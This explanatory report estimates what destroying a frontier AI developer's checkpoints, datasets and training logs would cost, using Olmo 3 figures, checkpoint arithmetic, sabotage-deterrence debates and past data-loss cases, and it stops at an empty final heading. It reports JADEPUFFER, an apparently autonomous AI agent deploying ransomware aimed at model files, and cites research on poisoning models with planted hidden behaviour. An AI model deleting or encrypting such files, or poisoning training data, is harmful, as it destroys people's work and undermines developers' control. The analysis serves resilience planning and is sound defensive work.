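# What destroying checkpoints, datasets and training logs would cost a frontier AI developer

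## What a frontier developer stores, and what losing it means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Almost everything it makes is a file. The model is a very long list of numbers, stored on disks along with the text it learned from, the human judgements that shaped its behaviour and the notes on the experiments behind its design. If a wipe (deletion, overwriting or irreversible encryption, whatever the motive) destroyed all these files, the company would still have its staff, its chips and, for a while, its customers. The question is what it would have to buy again, what it could rebuild and what it would have to do without.

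No developer has published an estimate of its own loss, so anyone who wants a figure has to work it out from what the files contain, how large they are, and which were made from which. Frontier companies disclose little of this, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, discloses nearly all of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code, intermediate snapshots and training logs behind a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Those models are small by frontier standards, but frontier developers should have the same kinds of files, because larger models go through the same broad stages.

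### From raw text to a released model

Work starts with collecting data. Ettinger and colleagues assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew from it the mix of about 6 trillion for the main stage of training. To get from the raw download to the mix, they removed duplicates, converted scientific PDFs to plain text and worked out how much of each source to include. After this stage, the developer's disks hold the pool, the pretraining corpus (the filtered material on which the model first trains), and the code and recipes that turned the pool into the corpus.

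A frontier corpus comes from more varied sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union market about the model Claude Opus 5, puts the training data at more than 10 trillion text tokens and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that the company's own crawler has collected since March 2024. The company also lists licensed works, private third-party datasets, physical texts, and chats and coding sessions from users who allowed their use. Other models generated some of the text and images, including Anthropic models that were never on the market. The corpus may also include data from employees' use of internal-only versions. The Common Crawl portion can be downloaded by anyone, but any data from those employee sessions probably exists only inside the company.

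Next, in pretraining, a training program feeds the corpus through the model and adjusts the model's weights, its learned numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. In the 32-billion-parameter run, Ettinger and colleagues followed the main stage with a shorter one on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and then with another that taught the model to handle long documents. They ran the middle stage twice in parallel and merged the results, so the "base model" that pretraining produced was made from several files. During the run, the program saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the run, and writes training logs, which record settings, measurements, failures and decisions.

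The base model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further in steps, called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on a score for each attempt. Each step has its own files. Records of people's judgements about which answer is better are called preference data, and a task with an automatic or human check of success is called a training environment. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training step several times with different settings, which produced candidate models in addition to the one they released.

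When a developer releases a model, it copies the finished weights to the servers that run it for customers. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough chips can run the model without anything else from training.

Each training stage after the first starts from a file saved by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of part of the training of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 family, at the 1-billion-parameter size. Repeating the middle stage required Ai2's snapshot from the end of the first stage, its configuration file, and 576 data files in a fixed order. Training on worked examples then started from the endpoint of the middle stage, preference training from the resulting model, and reinforcement learning from the preference-trained model.

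The harm from losing a file depends on which stage of training it comes from. A developer that loses its training corpus but keeps the finished weights can go on serving customers. If it loses the finished weights but keeps the base model, it can repeat post-training, provided the data for it survive. It cannot recover the base model from the finished one, because post-training changes the weights. A developer left with only the finished model would have to build its next variant on top of that model or pretrain again.

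### How large the files are

One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a frontier model, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training software, includes an internal model with two trillion among its benchmarks. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, so the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes (TB) and could fit on one portable drive.

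A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger, and the reason lies in how training works. At every step the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change. The common training algorithm, Adam, does not apply the gradient directly. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next change. These extra numbers are the optimizer state. The changes are often so small that 16-bit arithmetic would round them away, so the program also keeps a full-precision copy of each weight in 4 bytes. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add this up to 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy, 4 for the full-precision copy and 8 for the two averages. For the trillion-parameter model:

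10¹² parameters × (2 + 4 + 8) bytes = 14 × 10¹² bytes = 14 TB

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a full checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Some sources also give a figure of 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses it to count what the chips hold in memory, which includes 2 bytes for the gradient. A checkpoint can leave the gradient out because the next training step computes a new one.

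Formats vary widely. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises a real checkpoint from a model with 166.7 billion parameters. It takes up about 2.0 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter, because the software leaves out the 16-bit working copy and rebuilds it on loading. *M+Adam* (2026) compares leaner schemes, which store the averages, or even the weights, at lower precision. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) budgets memory for Muon, a newer algorithm that keeps one average for most weights where Adam keeps two. The table applies each count of bytes per parameter to the trillion-parameter model. Its last three rows come from memory budgets, excluding gradients, and a saved file would be about the same size.

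| What the checkpoint holds | Source of the count | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, full-precision weights, two full-precision averages | Han and colleagues | 14 | 14 TB |
| Full-precision weights, two full-precision averages | Tao and colleagues | 12 | 12 TB |
| Full-precision weights, two 16-bit averages | *M+Adam* | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full-precision weights, one full-precision average (Muon) | Yao and He | 8 | 8 TB |
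| 16-bit weights, two 16-bit averages | *M+Adam* | 6 | 6 TB |

A developer keeps many checkpoints, from its main runs and from experiments. No frontier company has said how many it retains, but as an illustration, a thousand checkpoints at 14 TB each would fill 14 petabytes (PB), or about 700 hard drives of 20 TB. At 6 bytes per parameter, they would fill 6 PB.

The size of a checkpoint's components is a poor guide to their importance. In the checkpoint that Tao and colleagues describe, everything apart from the weights and the averages fits into about 40 megabytes. This includes the step count, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and the list of data files, all of which are needed to resume the run exactly where it stopped. The optimizer state is much larger but only partly essential. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as something a checkpoint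 must include if training is to restart, while *LLMTailor* says that training can resume without it, but with large spikes or noisy updates. *LLMTailor*'s account is probably the better basis for estimating damage. On that account, a developer that has the weights of an interrupted run but not the optimizer state can still continue the run, though less smoothly and perhaps with some days of repair. Once a model is finished and in service, its optimizer state matters only to someone who wants to train it further.

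### Theft, tampering and destruction

Most public work on the security of these files concerns theft rather than destruction. RAND (2024), a widely used report on securing model weights, covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights and the misuse that could follow. It names the integrity and availability of models as important but leaves both out of its scope. That was reasonable for its purpose, but a thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original, and the owner is harmed because someone else can now compete or run the model with its safeguards removed. The report's conclusions therefore do not transfer to a wipe, where the harm comes from losing the file itself.

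How much each file matters also depends on whether the harm is theft or destruction. RAND concentrates on weights because they combine the compute, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, so a thief who has them can skip all three. An owner who loses the weights but still has the chips, data and know-how can train them again, though this costs money. RAND also explains that architecture and training data are harder to protect, because an engineer can leave with the architecture memorized and because much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers. The same facts help a developer recover from a wipe, since the engineer still remembers the architecture and many of the data sources still exist.

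Tampering leaves an altered file in place, and the owner may go on using it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, warns of covert sabotage that is very hard to detect and that gradually degrades a developer's work. Much of the harm comes from new training that builds on a bad file before anyone notices, and from having to work out afterwards which older copy is clean. A wipe is usually obvious within hours or days, so the main problem is recovery. Thiergart asks how long a sabotaged developer would need to become competitive again, and answers that it might be days, weeks or months, and that nobody really knows.

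### Counting the loss

The loss from a wipe has four parts:

total loss = compute to redo the work + value of the calendar time lost + replacement cost of data and records + what no one can replace at any price

The Olmo 3 figures show how the compute and time terms behave. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining, with its shorter follow-on stages, took about 47 of the days and post-training about 9. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a wipe had destroyed every checkpoint on the day the model was finished, and that the team still had its data and its recipe. Repeating the work would cost $2.75 million in compute and 56 days. If a copy of the base model had survived, the team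 would need to repeat only post-training:

9 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 ≈ $0.44 million

The difference between the two cases comes entirely from the recovery point, the moment to which the newest surviving copy takes the developer back.

Both figures assume that the team already knows what to do. Ettinger and colleagues note that their 56 days mostly reflect applying their best recipe, and exclude research ideas that could have made the schedule substantially longer. The final training run, which produces the released model, is only one part of research compute, the total that a developer spends on experiments, synthetic data and training. If the wipe also destroyed the records of how the recipe was developed, the developer would have to repeat some of that other spending, with the amount depending on what the staff remember.

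Time should be counted separately from money because spending more can recover only part of a delay. A developer can rent more chips, but post-training cannot begin until there is a base model to train. Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed days because they thought a single dollar figure did not represent what training takes. The cost of a day's delay also varies by developer. A non-profit laboratory may pay little beyond salaries, while a company with large revenues and close rivals could lose more from the delay than it spends on the chips.

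Replacement cost is what the developer would pay other people for new copies of licensed datasets, fresh human judgements, rebuilt training environments and another round of scanning. Chip time always counts under compute, even when the chips are regenerating synthetic data, and the time term covers only the revenue and competitive position the developer loses by waiting. This avoids counting the same harm twice.

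The irreplaceable losses can't really be added to the other costs, because they have no price. They include web pages that have since disappeared, the output of a model that no longer exists, and the record of why an experiment failed two years ago. Some of these would be painful to lose, but nobody may ever want the six-hundredth checkpoint of an abandoned run, even if it would be impossible to reproduce.

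## Three views of how much damage a wipe would do

Writers on the destruction of AI files disagree about which losses matter most, partly because they consider different victims. A security company considers a business that loses a model it has adapted to its own needs. Two researchers who study tampering consider a developer with paying customers, and expect that commercial pressure has already dealt with the problem. Analysts of US-China rivalry consider a national project and measure the damage in months. None of them estimates what a frontier developer would lose, but parts of each argument apply to that case.

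### A destroyed model has to be trained again

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published an analysis of ENCFORGE, ransomware (software that encrypts files so that the victim will pay for the key) aimed at the files that AI systems depend on. Sysdig calls the attacker behind it JADEPUFFER, an AI agent that seems to have worked largely on its own. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, counts about 180 file types on the program's target list and names 22 of them as formats for models, datasets or search indices. These include the common checkpoint formats, the standard format for sharing model weights and the main format for large training datasets. Much of the list has nothing to do with AI, including Apple documents and stored passwords. Still, the program's help text uses two model formats as its example of how to add file types, so Clark is probably right that its makers had AI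 companies in mind.

Clark estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned production model would take weeks or months and cost $75,000 to $500,000 in compute and engineering time. A business makes such a model by training an existing base model further on its own data. According to Clark, a single training run is fairly cheap, and most of the money goes on the several experimental runs needed to get a usable result and on the engineers who design and check them. The estimate is per model, and businesses often keep several variants on the same storage. Rebuilding ten variants separately would cost $0.75 million to $5 million, though shared data and code should reduce that.

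A backup recovers only the work done before it was made. Clark says that the business may have to redo weeks or months of training, fine-tuning and data preparation done between the last clean copy and the attack. If the training data was on the same machine, the delay and the cost are both greater, because the business must reconstruct its dataset before it can retrain or rebuild the search indices that used that data.

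Clark also writes that encrypted models cannot be restored, which is too strong. A model can be restored from a backup like any other file, and Clark advises readers to keep offline or unalterable snapshots of their models. The claim holds for a business that has no separate copy, but Clark gives no figure for how common that is.

Paying the ransom is a poor substitute for a backup. Clark found no sign that the attacker had copied any data out, so a victim who pays can get only a decryption key. In an earlier attack on a database, the same operator never stored the key, so paying could not have recovered the data. ENCFORGE's key handling would let the operator decrypt the files, but Clark reports no case of a victim paying and recovering them.

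Clark does not document any victim's loss, name a victim or give a count of encrypted files. Sysdig observed an attack on a single exposed server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on top of language models. The same operator had attacked that server before. Clark mentions "planted" text that the attacker understood during the earlier attack, which suggests that the server was a decoy, although Clark does not say so. Other coverage adds little. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports Sysdig's findings, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on JADEPUFFER notes that most public knowledge of the operator comes from Sysdig. The dollar range is therefore Sysdig's own estimate of what such a loss would cost, and Sysdig sells products for detecting attacks of this kind.

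The range is also far too low for a frontier developer. Suppose a business spent the whole $500,000 on chips at $2 per chip-hour:

$500,000 ÷ $2 = 250,000 chip-hours

250,000 chip-hours ÷ (1,024 chips × 24 hours) ≈ 10 days

That is about 10 days on the Olmo 3 cluster, compared with the 56 that the 32-billion-parameter model needed, and frontier models are much larger. The top of Clark's range is close to the $0.44 million that repeating only Olmo 3's post-training would cost, which makes sense because the base model survives in both cases. A business that has lost its fine-tuned model can usually download the base model again or get it from its supplier. A frontier developer is the supplier, so it can't get a replacement from anyone else if its base model is gone. Clark's dollar figures therefore don't apply to a frontier developer, although the account of how the losses build on one another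 does.

### Commercial pressure should already have limited the loss

Security specialists commonly divide their work into three aims: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it free of unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping systems running when people need them). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that AI companies neglect integrity but that market incentives already lead them to protect availability. They reason that an outage immediately cuts revenue and damages relations with customers, so a company will pay to prevent one without prompting from government. If this is right, a wipe at a frontier developer should do limited damage, because the company will already have the spare copies and machines it needs to keep operating.

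The argument is plausible, but Banerjee and Aarne give it only a few lines, and their example of a threat to availability is a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a data centre with traffic. Such an attack doesn't delete any files, so a developer could recover from it without backups. Withstanding one is therefore little evidence of how well the developer would recover from a wipe.

Banerjee and Aarne count the machines used for development under availability, along with those that serve customers. This helps their case, because an idle training cluster is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the Olmo 3 cluster costs about $49,000 a day whether or not it does useful work, and an illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. A developer therefore has good reason to save its progress in case a machine fails. It has less reason to prepare for deliberate deletion, which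 is rare, while machines fail all the time. Copies made for routine failures may also be stored where a single administrator's account can delete them all.

The commercial incentive also varies by file, so the market argument is strong for released weights but weak for research records. Customers would notice within minutes if the weights of a released model disappeared from the servers. Nobody outside the company would notice the loss of last year's preference data or of the training logs from an abandoned experiment, and revenue would not fall that week.

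Banerjee and Aarne rank tampering above outages with good reason, and tampering would also complicate recovery from a wipe. Their paper opens with an imagined case set in 2028, in which foreign agents corrupt the training data of a widely used coding model. The developer finds out nine months after the damage is done. By then nobody can separate the safe code from the rest, so companies and governments have to rewrite years of software. The paper also cites research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That few documents could easily go unnoticed in a corpus of trillions of tokens. If an intruder had access for some time before a wipe, the developer would have to check the surviving copies before training on them, and might have to use an older copy because the newest had been corrupted.

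Another reason to expect a limited loss is that much of what a developer knows also exists outside the files under attack. Staff remember which methods worked, and programmers often have copies of the code on their own machines. No study seems to have tested how much know-how would survive a wipe, so this is an inference, but research on theft supports it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the risks of advanced AI, treats protecting algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable) as a separate problem from protecting weights. A method that someone can memorise and take elsewhere, like the architecture in RAND's report, will survive the deletion of the files.

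The same research agenda suggests measuring a secret by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. If the Olmo 3 team forgot a method with a multiplier of 2 and could not rediscover it, repeating the $2.75 million run to the same standard would cost $5.5 million. A team that remembered everything would also not have to repeat its experiments, which take up much of a frontier developer's research compute.

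But an engineer may remember that a change to the data mix helped without remembering the proportions, or why the previous four attempts failed. Banerjee and Aarne also mention that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. People probably remember code less well if they did not write it. However, a developer that still had a working model, or could rent one, could use it to write the lost code again.

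Clark's account and Banerjee and Aarne's could both be right, because they describe different kinds of organisation. A business that keeps its only model and its data on one server would suffer as Clark says, while a developer with thousands of servers and many customers would probably keep its released models. Neither account establishes how well such a developer protects the files that customers never see.

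### The damage is time lost to a rival

The idea that sabotage matters mainly for its effect on a race comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper considers what states would do if a rival came close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that got there alone might be able to invent weapons faster than anyone could respond. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Either prospect gives rivals a strong reason to stop the project, and the authors expect rivals to try sabotage, starting with covert interference and escalating to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. The paper argues that because governments can foresee this, none will make an outright bid for dominance. It calls this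 mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Replacement cost hardly matters in this argument. A government that fears for its survival can pay for another training run, but it cannot recover the months in which a rival moved ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons for thinking that a state could impose such a delay. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mainly the lax security is relevant to a wipe, which destroys files but leaves the chips and power lines intact. A wipe should therefore cause a shorter delay than a successful missile strike, provided that the developer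 has surviving copies to restore.

Several critics think the victim would recover too quickly for the threat to work. David Abecassis makes this argument most directly in *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose pieces represent only their authors' views. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference long before the run ended. They could then start again or go back to the last good version. Abecassis concludes that sabotage delays a project without preventing its success, and that a delay will not deter a state that believes it is competing for world dominance.

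Some of the evidence comes from the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the ones it could have reached. Abecassis also describes tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The players commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects down. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped development, but admits that the sample is small. The outcomes also depend on what the games' designers and players assume about recovery.

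Abecassis has in mind a training run that somebody has spoiled while the earlier checkpoints remain, so the developer can go back to one of them. If a wipe destroys those checkpoints too, the developer can only start again. In the Olmo 3 example, going back to a checkpoint from three days earlier would set the developer back about three days, while starting again would set it back 56. Abecassis's objection is therefore sound if a copy of the checkpoints survives, but much weaker if none does.

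Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, base their argument more on dispersal. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training to another site or spread it across many sites, and a determined military project might go underground. They claim only that cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development. Their points mostly concern buildings and chips. A developer can't resume a training run at a second data centre if the only checkpoint is gone, although one that trains at several sites may well have files at each. Whether those files would survive depends on who can delete them, which distance alone does not determine.

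Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also reject MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Unlike Abecassis, who thinks deterrence fails because sabotage does too little damage, they think it could fail even if the damage were total. Critics of MAIM therefore do not necessarily believe that a developer would recover quickly from a wipe.

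In a later solo paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a serious difficulty for a bombing campaign but matters less for a wipe, since files in many buildings may depend on the same few administrators.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it goes ahead anyway, it reveals its intentions to its rivals, who can then prepare. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but in it they don't claim that an attack would do lasting damage. A developer would bear part of the cost they describe even if nobody ever attacked it. The reply also applies better to data centres than to files,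 because burying a data centre would be a far bigger undertaking than copying checkpoints to spare hard drives.

How well a project could recover depends partly on choices that governments and companies have yet to make, and writers disagree about which would be safer. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems and add redundancy, so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one could threaten only missile strikes, and a crisis could escalate quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want states to avoid hardening that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.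 Keeping backups on a few drives in a vault would hardly be that drastic, and it would shorten the delay a wipe could cause.

Numbers are rare in this debate. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives some, for a case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at about 70%. If it did, there is a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the chance that MAIM works roughly as described:

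0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The first two factors alone give 42%, which is closer to a forecast of serious damage. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and they cover attacks of every kind, from intrusions into training runs to the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions. Delaney does not estimate the effect of a wipe. The six months is a threshold for counting sabotage as successful, not an estimate of how long a developer would need to recover.

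Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, so a six-month delay to the whole American effort would have erased that lead. A wipe at one company would set the country back less, because the company's American competitors would carry on. The company might never regain its place, but the country would lose only that company's lead over the next-best American developer.

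The harm would be greater if the attacker copied the weights before deleting them, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival and needs three months to recover from a wipe. Deletion alone would cut its lead to three months. If the rival also stole the model and had enough chips to use it, the developer would be three months behind.

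The value of those months depends on how AI progresses. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI systems to eventually do all the research on their successors, at which point a small lead could grow into an overwhelming one. Losing even a few weeks might be decisive for a developer near that point. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years often passing before an advance has practical effects. If Mazarr is right, a three-month delay would be an expensive but ordinary setback.

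### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to facts about the particular developer, and outsiders can see few of them. Five questions matter most:

1. Does any copy survive? Clark's worst case has none, and Abecassis assumes that there is always an earlier version to go back to. A great deal depends on whether the developer keeps isolated copies, meaning ones that nobody can alter or delete with the access that reaches the originals.

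2. How old is the newest copy? On the Olmo 3 cluster, each day of training since the last surviving checkpoint would cost about $49,000 and a day to repeat. A copy may also be older than it looks, if the developer has to go further back to find one that it trusts.

3. How quickly could the developer retrain? With twice as many chips, and no loss of efficiency, the 56-day Olmo 3 schedule would shrink to 28 days for the same $2.75 million. A frontier developer may have no such spare capacity unless it takes chips away from its customers or its other research.

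4. Which data and records could it replace? Clark is right that missing data can hold up retraining however many chips are available. Surviving know-how makes the loss smaller, but nobody has measured how much of the written record a team could reconstruct from memory.

5. What does a day of delay cost? In a complete rerun of Olmo 3, the delay would cost more than the computing as soon as a day was worth more than the day's rent on the cluster, again about $49,000. A government that believes it is in a race for dominance would value a day at far more than that.

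## Whether any copy would survive

Whether a model survives depends less on the number of copies than on whether at least one is out of reach of whatever destroys the rest. A developer with forty copies could still lose the model if one administrator's account or one automated command can delete them all.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how large the difference is. Suppose that accidents such as disk failures give each copy a 1% chance of disappearing in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing three copies this way is one in a million. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that someone, by malice or mistake, deletes everything that a single account can reach:

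chance of losing all three = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.5%

Going from three copies to ten leaves the answer at 0.5%. One extra copy that the account cannot reach does far more, even if it has a 10% chance of proving unreadable when the developer needs it:

0.5% × 0.1 = 0.05%

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one shared failure is likelier than several separate ones in the same year.

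### Four kinds of copy

Replication keeps two or more live copies in sync, so the developer can switch to another copy if a disk fails or a building burns down. But it applies every change to all the copies, including deletions, so it does little against a wipe.

Versioned storage keeps the earlier state of a file when someone changes or deletes it, usually for a fixed period. An engineer who deletes the wrong folder can restore it. The protection ends when the period runs out or when someone with enough authority deletes the old versions too.

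With write-once storage, nobody can alter or delete a file before a date the owner chose when saving it. In its strict forms, this applies to administrators too. An offline backup is a copy on tapes or drives with no network connection, so an attacker with only remote access can't reach it. It is usually older than other kinds of backup, because someone has to connect the drives to update it.

| Kind of copy | Fire in one building | Mistaken deletion | Hostile use of an administrator's account |
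|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Survives if the copies are in different buildings | Lost at the next synchronisation | Lost |
| Versioned storage | Survives if stored elsewhere | Survives until the old versions expire | Usually lost |
| Write-once storage | Survives if stored elsewhere | Survives until the lock expires | Survives until the lock expires, if the storage account stays open |
| Offline backup | Survives if stored elsewhere | Survives | Survives |

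Only write-once and offline copies are likely to count as isolated, and a write-once copy may not count if it shares a cloud account with the original. If a developer encrypts every copy with one key and loses that key, it can no longer read any of them, including the isolated ones.

### What survived in past losses

No frontier developer has reported losing its models in a wipe, so the best evidence comes from other large organisations, several of which had many copies.

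In December 2021 a faulty script on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted research files for almost two days. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, had updated the script, which was meant to delete log files more than ten days old. According to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*, the new version overwrote the old one while the old one was still running. This left some variables undefined, so the script deleted the wrong files. The Stack reports that HPE accepted "100% responsibility".

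Kyoto University first feared that it had lost nearly 100 TB. Its notice, *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), gives corrected figures of about 77 TB and 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. Backups could not restore the files of four of those groups. The notice does not give the share of files lost permanently, and some coverage mistook the share of groups for nearly a third of the data. The deletion script spared files that users had updated since 3 December. A similar deletion at an AI developer would spare work in progress but destroy finished datasets and old checkpoints, which nobody edits.

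Kyoto's backup was a form of replication. The system periodically updated a second storage volume to match the first, deleting any files that were missing from the first. According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the system was changed after the accident and now keeps deleted files for about a week. That would have been long enough for this accident, which lasted 43 hours, but not for a deletion that nobody noticed for a month. The university also advised users to keep their own copies of important files on another system. Neither notice gives a recovery date for the ten groups that got their files back. The backup service began to resume on 31 January 2022, more than six weeks after the university discovered the loss.

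South Korea's government lost more than ten times as much data in September 2025, when a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon destroyed 96 government systems. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which stored 858 TB of civil servants' working documents online. The government concluded that it could not recover the files, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. Restoring the other systems took time even where backups existed. By 2 October, six days after the fire, 110 of the 647 affected systems were running again.

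Sources disagree about how many people used G-Drive. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* gives about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies, while Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* gives 125,000 officials. They also differ on why it had no backup. Government Technology repeats an allegation that G-Drive was too large to copy. Size alone is a weak explanation:

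858 TB ÷ 20 TB per drive ≈ 43 drives

The Asia Business Daily attributes the problem to storage that was large and slow. This is more plausible, since the time needed to copy the data can be a bigger obstacle than the price of the drives. For a frontier developer, 858 TB is a modest amount, enough to hold about 61 full checkpoints of the one-trillion-parameter model at 14 TB each. If a government could leave that much data without a second copy, a developer might do the same with a larger archive that brings in no revenue.

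The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the interior ministry had told officials to save their work on G-Drive and not on office computers. Such a rule has good security reasons behind it, but it also removed the informal copies that might have reduced the loss.

When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in June 2017, a copy of essential network data survived only by accident. NotPetya destroyed data on the machines it reached and cost its many victims more than $10 billion in total, by the estimate that RAND cites. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, Maersk found backups of almost all its individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of its domain controllers, the machines that record who is allowed to use the network. Its domain controllers, about 150 in all, synchronised with one another so that any one could stand in for the rest. NotPetya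 wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

Staff carried the Ghanaian data to England by hand. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, but Greenberg found that some employees kept rebuilding for nearly two months. Backups held most of the data, which the usual summary, that Maersk rebuilt its network from one server, leaves out. But the backups were not much use until the company had a domain controller again. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its weights survived but the systems that control access to them did not.

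UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost its systems in May 2024 without any attacker. It rented a private section of Google's cloud and kept duplicates in two regions. Google's system deleted the whole subscription, including both duplicates. Google later explained that one of its operators had left a setting blank when creating the service, which gave it a fixed term and led to automatic deletion when the term ended. Members could see their accounts again after about a week, and some services took longer. In a joint statement, UniSuper and Google credited the recovery to backups that the fund held with another provider. Google's later account added that backups in a separate Google storage service had also survived and helped with the restoration. That service was outside the deleted subscription.

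The one well-known case at an AI developer is also the hardest to assess. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. People had claimed online that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. That would rent the cluster that trained Olmo 3 for about 22 days, although the damages claimed may not match the actual loss. In its statement, ByteDance did not say whether any files were lost, which copies survived or how long the project took to recover. The case therefore provides little evidence beyond suggesting that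 a junior employee may be able to disrupt training.

In an ordinary ransomware attack, the attackers usually go looking for the backups. Sophos, which sells security products, commissioned a survey in early 2024 of 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered ransomware in the previous year. Of these, 94% said that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded:

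0.94 × 0.57 ≈ 54% of victims

In a Sophos survey, only 26% of victims whose backups were compromised had fully recovered within a week, compared with 46% of the others. In 2025 Veeam, which sells backup software, reported that attackers had targeted the backups of 89% of the victims it surveyed. Both companies benefit if customers worry about backups, and the answers were self-reported. Technology companies also did better than average. In the Sophos survey, only 30% of attempts on backups in the IT and telecoms sector succeeded. A frontier developer might do better still, but 30% is too high for it to assume that its backups would survive an attack.

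### Where a frontier developer's files are

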